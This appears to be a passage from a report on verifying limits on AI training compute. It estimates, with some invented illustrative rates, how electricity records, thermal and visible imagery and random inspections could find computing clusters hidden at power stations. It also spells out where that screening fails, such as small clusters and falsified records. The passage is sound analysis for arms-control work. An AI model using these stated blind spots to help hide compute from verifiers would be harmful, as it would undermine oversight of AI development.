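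Monitoring should vary by site. Milojevich and colleagues propose that research reactors report monthly, weekly or daily, depending on their priority. The operator would deposit its figures in an electronic mailbox, where neither the operator nor the Agency could change them later. If host plants reported this way, their operators couldn't alter old temperature records to fit a new explanation. Permanent meters could then go only to the plants with the most spare cooling or the least reliable records.

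A simple count shows how much records and images might help. Suppose that 5 of the 1,122 American stations each hide a cluster behind the meter, and that the verifier can use electricity records to catch 95 per cent of such clusters, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The verifier then checks thermal and visible images of the stations that set off the alarm. Suppose these images show an unexplained building or row of transformers at 80 per cent of the stations with a cluster and 20 per cent of the others. The 80 and 20 per cent rates are invented for illustration.

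| Stage | Stations without a cluster | Stations with a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All stations | 1,117 | 5 |
| Records set off the alarm | 56 | 4.8 |
| Images also look suspicious | 11 | 3.8 |

The verifier would have 15 stations to inspect, and about 4 of them would have a cluster. If it instead visited 15 stations chosen at random, it would have only about a 1 in 15 chance of reaching one with a cluster. The combined evidence would also give the verifier a specific reason to request each inspection.

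Small clusters would mostly escape this screening. At a 1,000 MW nuclear station where the verifier knows reactor power to 0.5 per cent, a 10 MW cluster would set off the records alarm only about 22 per cent of the time. If all five clusters were like this, the two stages would find about one of them. The count also assumes that errors in the records are unrelated to errors in the images, and that the host government hasn't falsified the records.

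The verifier should therefore inspect some stations that look normal. Choosing 5 per cent of the unflagged stations at random each year would add about 55 visits. Each cluster missed by the screening would then have a 5 per cent chance of being inspected in any year and a 23 per cent chance over five years. Random inspection would be a weak safeguard against a training run lasting a few months, though somewhat better against a cluster that a state wants to keep for years.
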